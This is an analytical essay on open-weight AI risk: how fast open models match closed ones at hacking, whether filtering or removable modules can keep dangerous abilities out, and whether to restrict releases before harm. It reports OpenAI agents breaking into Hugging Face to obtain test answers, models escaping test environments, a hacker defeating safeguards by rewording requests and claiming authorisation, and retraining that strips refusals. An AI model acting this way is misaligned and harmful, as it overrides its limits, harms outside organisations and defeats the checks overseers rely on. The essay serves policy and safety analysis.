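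The cost of running a model affects who can use it after an open release. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. If the same held for hacking, a model equal to Mythos Preview would run on a good home computer by about April 2027. But the finding predates the Mythos leap and concerned general performance, so it is a weak basis for that date.

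Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer that is behind copy some skills without working out how to teach them. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If distillation explains much of the short lag between closed and open models, companies with closed models could lengthen it by detecting and blocking customers who collect outputs in bulk.

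If open models catch up by distilling closed ones, restricting access to the best closed models should slow them down. Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, so it would have been hard to distil, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at writing exploits within five months. This suggests Z.AI didn't need to copy Mythos's outputs, although it could have learned from other closed models that were easier to access.

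The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open models come from. Training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about a seventh of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could a smaller budget or more efficient methods. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but people in other countries can still run weights that are already public, using chips they are free to buy.

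The lag also depends on whether developers publish their weights. Meta released the Llama models openly, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's general index, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released the same month. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, an open model would have been about level with Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Alibaba has also kept some of its Qwen models closed.

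If every developer stopped publishing models, the lag between open and closed models would grow by a month each month, whatever happened to training costs or chips. But one company near the frontier is enough to keep the lag short if it keeps publishing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it almost without restriction. Governments may also decide for companies whether to publish.

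### Ability and harm have different dates

A forecast that open models will match Mythos by November is about test scores. Harm could begin earlier, because many crimes don't require a model that good. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS examined his files and found that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest.

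Both models were closed, and their safeguards hardly slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past the safeguards by rewording his requests and claiming that the companies had authorised the work. Uren thinks he could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, open models were already capable enough for this kind of crime before GLM-5.3 came out, and a forecast of when they will match Mythos can't be used to predict when such crimes would start.

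Harm could also come later than the ability, or not at all, if defenders use the lag to find and fix flaws. Epoch's figures reflect some of this work in the months after the Mythos announcement. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch can't say how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from the money that Anthropic and others spent on looking. Either way, attackers will have fewer old flaws to exploit with an open model released after the repairs.

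New flaws keep appearing, though, and a five-month head start doesn't help with those discovered after it ends. For these, the speed of repair matters more than the lag. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Epoch expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast of harm depends on what defenders do. Testing it would require agreeing in advance on what counts as a big increase and by when it should appear, then tracking successful attacks, how quickly organisations patched and, where possible, which models the attackers used. AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones can suggest roughly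 when to start tracking, but not how large the increase would be.

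## Can dangerous abilities be left out of an open model?

Forecasts of dangerous open models assume that as models get better in general, they also get better at dangerous tasks. That assumption would no longer hold if developers could build a model that is good at medicine and programming but no help to someone making a weapon. Most developers have tried to do this by training a finished model to withhold dangerous information. A newer approach is to keep that information out of the model from the start.

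### Why refusals come off

In refusal training, a developer gives a finished model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds, but what it learned earlier stays in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe the change as a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities. Someone who retrains the model to comply doesn't have to teach it anything about weapons or hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already made thousands of versions of open text models with the safeguards disabled.

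Some developers have tried to remove the skill itself from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up. But researchers who attacked the best unlearning methods undid them within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking wore off quickly even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might remove the protection by accident.

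### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether leaving text about hazardous biology out of a model's training data would keep the model from learning the subject.

The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a further check and stayed in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest and separated hazardous documents from those that only used words like "pathogen". The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

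The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on all the data. For another, they removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. For a third, they used the classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

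They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, while random guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores did not suffer on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

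The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the hazardous-biology documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. Models protected only by later training withstood less than a tenth as much.

An attacker could easily afford more steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost less than $150 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The documents and questions they used cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They say nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is. The obstacle would also have to stop every group that might publish an altered copy.

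### What a filtered model can look up

A model can use a fact it hasn't memorised if someone includes that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the summary before answering. Models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the summaries, but none of the models withstood retraining and access to the summaries together.

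This matters more if the model can search the web, pick out the right papers and explain them to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand them. If the user has to find the paper, the model adds less, since he could read it without the model. *Open Technical Problems* notes that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. A model that knows no virology may likewise be a poor guide to the virology literature, but the paper reports no known direct test of this in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, still lists retrieval from outside sources as a limit on what developers can guarantee by filtering.

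### Do the results hold for larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, so their results are limited evidence of what filtering would do to a leading model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect changes with size by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. They also filtered more finely, and could hide just the medical words in a biology article instead of deleting the whole article.

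At the largest size, the model whose training data was filtered word by word predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model filtered word by word scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

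The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models got larger. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same for virology in models with up to 5 billion weights. But it also found that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than smaller filtered ones.

Filtering may therefore delay an ability without preventing it. Suppose filtering always reduces a model's effective computing power on the filtered subject by a factor of 7,000, and developers use four times as much computing power each year. A filtered model would match today's unfiltered one on that subject in a little over six years. With a factor of 30, it would take about two and a half years. The delays will be longer if the gap keeps widening as models grow. These are rough illustrations, since nobody has measured either factor on a leading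 model and predicting medical text is not the same as practising medicine.

Results from commercial models are less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems* notes that filtering training data did little to limit dangerous abilities in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though the reason is hard to determine because companies seldom disclose how much data they removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering hacking skills out of one of the most capable open models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on later training, and gives 4 November as the deadline for releasing the weights.

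According to Maier (2026), Moonshot noticed that *Kimi K3.1 Pro* got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the result on its own unpublished test. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The table includes scores for other models from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

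| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The unfiltered model scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released model, which was filtered, scored 48 points higher, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. That may understate the effect, because the unfiltered model was close to the top of the scale. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one.

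Moonshot also began filtering later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the data before training began. Kimi K3.1 Pro started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned, and a model filtered from the start might be worse at hacking. But Kimi K3 could solve only a third of the tasks, so most of the new model's success depended on later training with the data the filter left in. Either ordinary programming practice makes a model better at exploiting flaws, or the filter missed a lot of security material. We can't determine which from Moonshot's comparison.

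For someone worried about the trend, the comparison with Kimi K3 matters more. About three months after that model's launch, Moonshot had a filtered successor that solved more than twice as many of the tasks. A company could truthfully announce with every release that it had reduced the model's hacking ability, even though each model was better at hacking than the last. Anyone who wanted a model slightly better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro could already download DeepSeek's. Moonshot says only that it aims not to push the frontier of hacking ability forward with open weights, and does not claim to have made its model harmless.

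The Indian Express reports that nobody had independently verified the scores when Moonshot announced them. The scores also measure the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model on security material, much of which is public. A shortage of data would be much less of an obstacle than it might be for an attacker in biology.

### Why biology may be easier to separate

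O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work badly on general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, for example, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Much hazardous knowledge in biology consists of precise facts. A model can be excellent at reasoning and still be unable to give the result of an experiment that was missing from its training data.

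Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw, a hacker has to read code, work out what it does and notice where it does something its author didn't intend. A programmer fixing bugs does the same, so a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers, its main paying customers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the best closed models owed their lead over Kimi K3 more to reliability on long tasks than to knowledge of security, and removing security articles from the training data won't stop a model from becoming more reliable.

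Skill at hacking is partly separable from skill at other work, since Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. But Moonshot sharply raised its score on exploits within about three months, even with security data removed, so such a gap may not last.

Biology may not stay separable either. According to *Open Technical Problems*, filtering out a whole field of science seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic within it. So a developer may have to remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Models can also infer things from their training data that no single document states. Nobody knows whether a capable enough model could work out dangerous biology from text that passed a filter.

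### Removable modules

A developer that filters its training data gets one model with a fixed set of abilities, which is why Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument". A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user would need different models, and training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, developed GRAM, a method for producing several versions of a model from one training run. They add small modules to every layer, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.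 Afterwards the developer can delete the virology module and keep everything else.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights, using four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. One training run gave them five versions of the model, which would otherwise have taken five runs.

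GRAM also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. A filter can't remove virology papers that nobody has labelled, so the model learns from them like any other text. In GRAM, the knowledge in those papers still tended to end up in the virology module.

A developer could publish an open model without its virology module and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through its own service. It would then lose less by leaving virology out of the public model, although it would have to protect the module from theft. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentioned the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open models safer.

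GRAM is still a long way from that, and Anthropic hasn't used it in any of its products. To test whether deleted knowledge would come back, Roland and colleagues retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with more data to recover some of that knowledge. They also measured the model's cybersecurity ability by how well it predicted research papers. A model could predict papers poorly and still be good at breaking into computers, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests.

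### What remains unsolved

*Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems at five stages of a model's life. The table gives an example from each.

| Stage | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Filtering text in many languages, as well as images and video |
| Training | Removing a skill so that retraining doesn't quickly restore it |
| Testing | Deciding which alterations testers should try before release |
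| Release | Letting people run most of a model while the developer keeps the rest |
| Tracking | Identifying altered copies and the models they came from |

Testing might be the easiest area to improve, because developers could start by doing more of what is already possible. The paper identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes. Besides retraining a model, users can merge it with another or delete some of its weights, and a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another.

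A developer could keep control of a model for longer by keeping a few of its layers on the developer's own server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large one. A developer could also encrypt the weights before publishing them, so that people can run the model only on requests the developer has encrypted for them. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

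Researchers are also working on cryptographic records that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. With such a record, outsiders could check whether Moonshot had removed the security material, but they would still have to test the model to find out how well it can hack.

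## Should restrictions wait for demonstrated harm?

Nobody can yet reliably keep hacking skills out of a capable open model, so governments have to decide whether to restrict the release of such models and how much evidence they need first. American technology companies argued about this publicly in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies suspected of copying American models through distillation.

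### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. By August, the letter had about 270 signatories, including Amazon, the research group EleutherAI and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, but not Anthropic.

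The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model when they release it and altered copies are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. They say that openness allows "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and that many people simply assume closed models are safer. They point out that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

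The letter doesn't define "premature" or "demonstrated". It mentions demonstrated harms in a passage on the benefits of letting many people test a model, so the signatories probably didn't mean the phrase as a legal standard. Under a strict reading, governments shouldn't restrict a model until it has hurt somebody, though a looser reading could also count a careful test in which the model does something dangerous. The difference mattered within weeks, when Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Testers found that the model could build working attacks on its own, but nobody has publicly traced serious damage to it.

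Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought this would do nothing about misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights.

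To deal with misuse, he proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

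Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. Like the signatories, he wanted targeted rules to deal with abusive distillation. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

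White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The testing he proposed would apply to Anthropic's models too. The signatories also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and many of the other signatories build products on those models.

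### What counts as evidence

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight policy, sets a stricter standard than either side did in the July exchange. The table compares all three.

| Position | What somebody has to show | If nobody has shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter, read strictly | The model has caused harm | The developer may release it |
| Amodei's reply | What the model can do in tests before release | The developer has to test it first |
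| *Beyond the Binary* | The model is safe enough to release | The developer keeps it closed |

Amodei's proposal uses the capability trend only to justify setting up tests before they are urgently needed. The decision about each model then depends on its own test results. Someone who thinks all the forecasts of dangerous open models are wrong could still support the proposal, and would expect most models to pass.

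But Amodei didn't say what result should stop a release, and a mandatory test without a pass mark restricts very little. Tests can also miss harms that appear in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

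Some supporters of open release also accept testing as a condition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that the leading American companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would regularly publish capable open models, once these had passed independent risk evaluations. This proposal is closer to Amodei's standard than to a strict reading of the letter.

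In November, the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argued that government restrictions on open models posed a greater risk "right now" than the models' effect on security. Even if that is true, it doesn't address concerns about the models of 2027.

### The case for waiting for a small attack

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, favours waiting even though he doubts that open release can last. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but demands action, often too much of it, once one has begun. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited political support to push for early action only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

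He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning. He doesn't think hacking is one. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses.

Alexander finds biological attacks scarier but applies the same reasoning to them. He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person, so attacks with them are hard to scale up. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects governments to ban everything once someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax kills two.

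He raises what he considers the strongest objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness but before it increases that effectiveness a thousandfold. He answers that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. Even if it doesn't, he expects hacking alone to alarm people enough.

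### How likely is it that no warning comes?

A simple model shows how much the objection depends on the number of attempts. Suppose people attempt biological attacks at random times, at an average rate of *r* a year, and AI takes one year to go from giving attackers modest help to extreme help. The chance that nobody tries during that year is *e*^(−*r*), which is about 61% with one attempt every two years (*r* = 0.5) and about 5% with three attempts a year.

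Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.5 to 3 over the year, it averages 1.75, and the chance of no attempt falls from 61% to 17%.

But an attempt serves as a warning only if somebody recognises it as one. If an anthrax letter kills two people, investigators may find no sign that the sender used AI, especially if he ran an open model on his own computer and wiped the disk. Responding also takes time, so a warning near the end of the year comes too late. The table gives the chance of no useful warning, assuming each attempt is equally likely to be recognised.

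| Attempts per year | All recognised | One in four recognised | One in four recognised, and the response takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 3 | 5% | 47% | 69% |
| 52 | Almost 0% | Under 0.001% | 0.2% |

The bottom row is closer to hacking, where attempts are constant and far more frequent than one a week. Even if investigators linked only a small fraction of break-ins to open models, they would soon have some cases. Recognizing when to act is harder, because an AI-assisted break-in looks much like any other. Officials may see a gradual increase in an old problem and never treat any one attack as the moment to act.

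Alexander gives no estimate of *r* for biology, but his objection assumes that it is low. At one attempt every two years, waiting for a small biological attack is more likely than not to fail in this model, even if investigators recognise every attempt. The same is true at one attempt a year if they miss a third of the attempts. If the rate is that low, his case depends on a ban that follows a hacking disaster and also covers models that are dangerous in biology. Judging by the 2026 tests, hacking will probably become a serious problem first. But a government alarmed by hacking might respond with measures that do nothing about biology, such as requiring companies to install security updates faster or requiring developers to filter out security data, as Moonshot did.

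In his reply to Amodei, the programmer who blogs as antirez gives another reason to expect a warning. Developers release open models only after similar closed models have been in use for some time, so he thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside one of the leading companies. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is consistent with that prediction. Alexander also expects the lead of closed models, which he puts at about six months, to leave time to prepare if open models threaten to escape human control.

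A closed model can reveal a dangerous ability months before an open model has it. It gives weaker evidence about misuse, because the company may block the people whose attacks would have served as a warning. If a closed model refuses every would-be poisoner who asks for help, the public learns little about what those people would have done with that help.

### What a ban after an attack would leave in circulation

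A ban can stop the next release, but the model that helped with the attack will still be in circulation, and so will anything published while legislators were debating. Suppose, using Alexander's own figures, that AI's help to an attacker grows from twofold to a thousandfold over one year. Suppose also that it grows at a steady percentage rate and that developers publish open models as soon as each level is reached. After three months, the best open model makes an attacker about 9 times as effective. If the first attack happens then and a ban takes another six months, the best open model by that time makes an attacker about 210 times as effective, and people can keep using it indefinitely.

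Abilities may grow much more slowly than this, which would give legislators more time. But the ban would also have to work in every country with a capable developer, and most of the leading open models come from China. Amodei acknowledged the same difficulty with testing, which he said would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would benefit too.

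Alexander also expects governments to overreact, but so far the American government has done less than he predicted. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a programme to test powerful models before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that companies could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days beforehand. Over the next two months OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, which made the programme more urgent.

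Even so, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August the White House told companies it would exempt open-weight models from the programme. The models that escaped were closed and did limited damage, so this wasn't a full test of Alexander's prediction. But the exemption shows that a government can leave open models out of even a voluntary programme just after alarming incidents. In November, after the October break-ins, the Cato Institute was still discussing government restrictions on open models as a possibility.

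A strong reaction could also be bad for people who value open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, and that a single one could "end openness altogether". Alexander expects much the same reaction and relies on it to stop the most dangerous releases. But a ban written in panic might also cover models for translation and medical note-taking that never endangered anyone. A threshold agreed in advance would give a frightened legislature something narrower to adopt, so supporters of open release have their own reason to want one.

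### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to interpret. A government that acts early may commit to measures that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. Their report describes the choice without recommending a policy.

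It also gives an example of how early rules can go wrong. A legal limit on the computing power used in training can miss capable models, because developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it runs.

Their report also shows how evidence lags behind AI development. It came out in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos two months later, and by the end of August an open model could write exploits almost as well. Bengio and colleagues note that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

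Evidence is slow to arrive partly because AI companies know far more about their models than governments do and keep much of it private, sometimes for good commercial reasons. A company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. More research alone won't produce the missing evidence if the people who hold it have little reason to share it. Bengio and colleagues report that several governments have begun to require or encourage safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

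In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, without conclusive evidence of danger, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These precautions had fairly small drawbacks because a company can loosen the filters on a closed model if later studies show they were unnecessary. An open developer can't be sure that people will keep a filter, so it has to change the model itself or delay the release. Either has greater drawbacks if the worry turns out to be groundless. Doubtful evidence is therefore a weaker reason for caution with open models, although mistakenly releasing a dangerous one is also harder to correct.

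Defences also take time to build. Amodei compared defending against a new pandemic virus with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, and said it would take several years even in the best case. If a dangerous open model is two years away and the defence takes three, work on the defence has to begin before anyone can demonstrate harm. This justifies paying for vaccines and better screening of DNA orders now, but it justifies restricting releases now only if the restriction would give defenders time that they need and can use.

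Governments can also shorten their response time by deciding in advance what would trigger action. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. A legislature could do the same with a law that takes effect when an open model passes a named test. In the example with three attempts a year and one in four recognised, cutting the response time from six months to almost nothing lowers the chance of no useful warning from 69% to 47%. A trigger based on tests doesn't depend on an attack, so it would help even if none came.

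According to The Straits Times, Sean Cairncross, the US government's cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the approval process. That is a good reason not to write today's benchmarks into a law, but a law could require an agency to choose the tests and revise them as models improve.

### Restricting early to set a precedent

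Some people would oppose the release of fairly safe models now, before open release becomes so routine that governments can't stop the release of dangerous ones. An early restriction could establish that the public may review decisions to publish weights.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejects this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He argues that campaigners would have to fight popular opponents over a demand they did not fully believe in, and that even a victory might not achieve much. He thinks the early releases may do more good than harm because they help safety research outside AI companies, even though he expects many deaths from models that can help amateurs make biological weapons.

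Greenblatt also guesses that most large AI companies and governments will lose interest in open release once models can do serious AI research or spread and maintain themselves without human help. If so, the precedent would prevent few releases that would otherwise have happened. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed mildly supports this, but Z.AI published GLM-5.3, and it takes only one such company to make a dangerous model openly available. Greenblatt allows that a company might underestimate its model, or have a commercial reason to release even a very capable one. An American precedent wouldn't bind Z.AI in either case.

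Early restrictions can also set the wrong precedent. If a government restricts a model that proves harmless, opponents will cite that case for years, as they still cite GPT-2. Alexander thinks a campaign for preventive restrictions would use up all the political support available to people worried about AI "and still fail".

One could reply that waiting is also politically risky. After a disaster, legislators tend to turn to whatever proposal is ready, so someone has to write a good one beforehand and persuade people to take it seriously. But this is an argument for preparing a law, and its supporters can make it without pretending that today's models are dangerous. Alexander leaves room for this by supporting policies that are good for other reasons, even if they make open release harder, provided their supporters admit it.

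Greenblatt and Alexander both want people to state their predictions publicly. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought it would be useful for some people to say in advance that releasing such models was a terrible idea, so that they would have credibility if things went wrong. They would be more credible if they named the ability, the kind of attack and a date. Greenblatt would also hold companies to their own safety policies. If a developer promises not to publish a model above a certain level of biological ability and then publishes one, critics can object to the broken promise without proving that anyone has died.

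## Do the benefits of open release outweigh the risk?

Greenblatt's position shows that someone can accept a forecast of many deaths and still think open release may do more good than harm. It makes sense to judge benefits the way Kapoor and colleagues judge risks, by what a release adds to what people already have. For example, a hospital that can do its work with last year's open model gains little from the release of this year's model.

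### Research, control, price and power

Safety researchers have one of the best reasons to need weights. Some study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and Tse and colleagues point out that a company's programming interface doesn't show this. Researchers also need weights to test whether a safeguard survives retraining, or to repeat somebody else's experiment on exactly the same model.

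Researchers don't always need the newest model, and a company could give vetted ones deeper access without publishing anything. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of open weights would be substantially smaller if companies did this for safety researchers. But the company would then choose who checks its claims.

Other users want control. A clinic can run an open model without sending patient records to another company or needing a reliable internet connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer regions risk missing out on AI's benefits if they can't build on existing models. Users can also lose access to a closed model suddenly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody found a way around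 Fable's safeguards on hacking. No government can cut off a model that people have already downloaded in this way, which benefits users but also worries critics.

Open models can also be much cheaper. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models, and that Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90%. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much these companies would lose if developers withheld only the few models with dangerous abilities.

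The effect of open release on the distribution of power is harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are open. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions on such models excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. But open release can also create single points of failure. Tse and colleagues note that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to the applications that use it, and the model's developer can't make anyone install the fix.

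Open weights also reach people who are already powerful. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* calls open models an important public good, but claims that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. It also recounts an exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought that by 2028 far stronger closed systems would probably find and stop any terrorists using an open model. The essay objects that this would require something close to worldwide surveillance. If so, spreading dangerous models could leave power more concentrated than before, in the hands of whoever runs the surveillance.

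### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best-known case of an open model helping a defender comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing the agents' hacking skills with their refusals reduced, and that they broke in to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days earlier, describes the response. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The security team wanted AI models to go through the log, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

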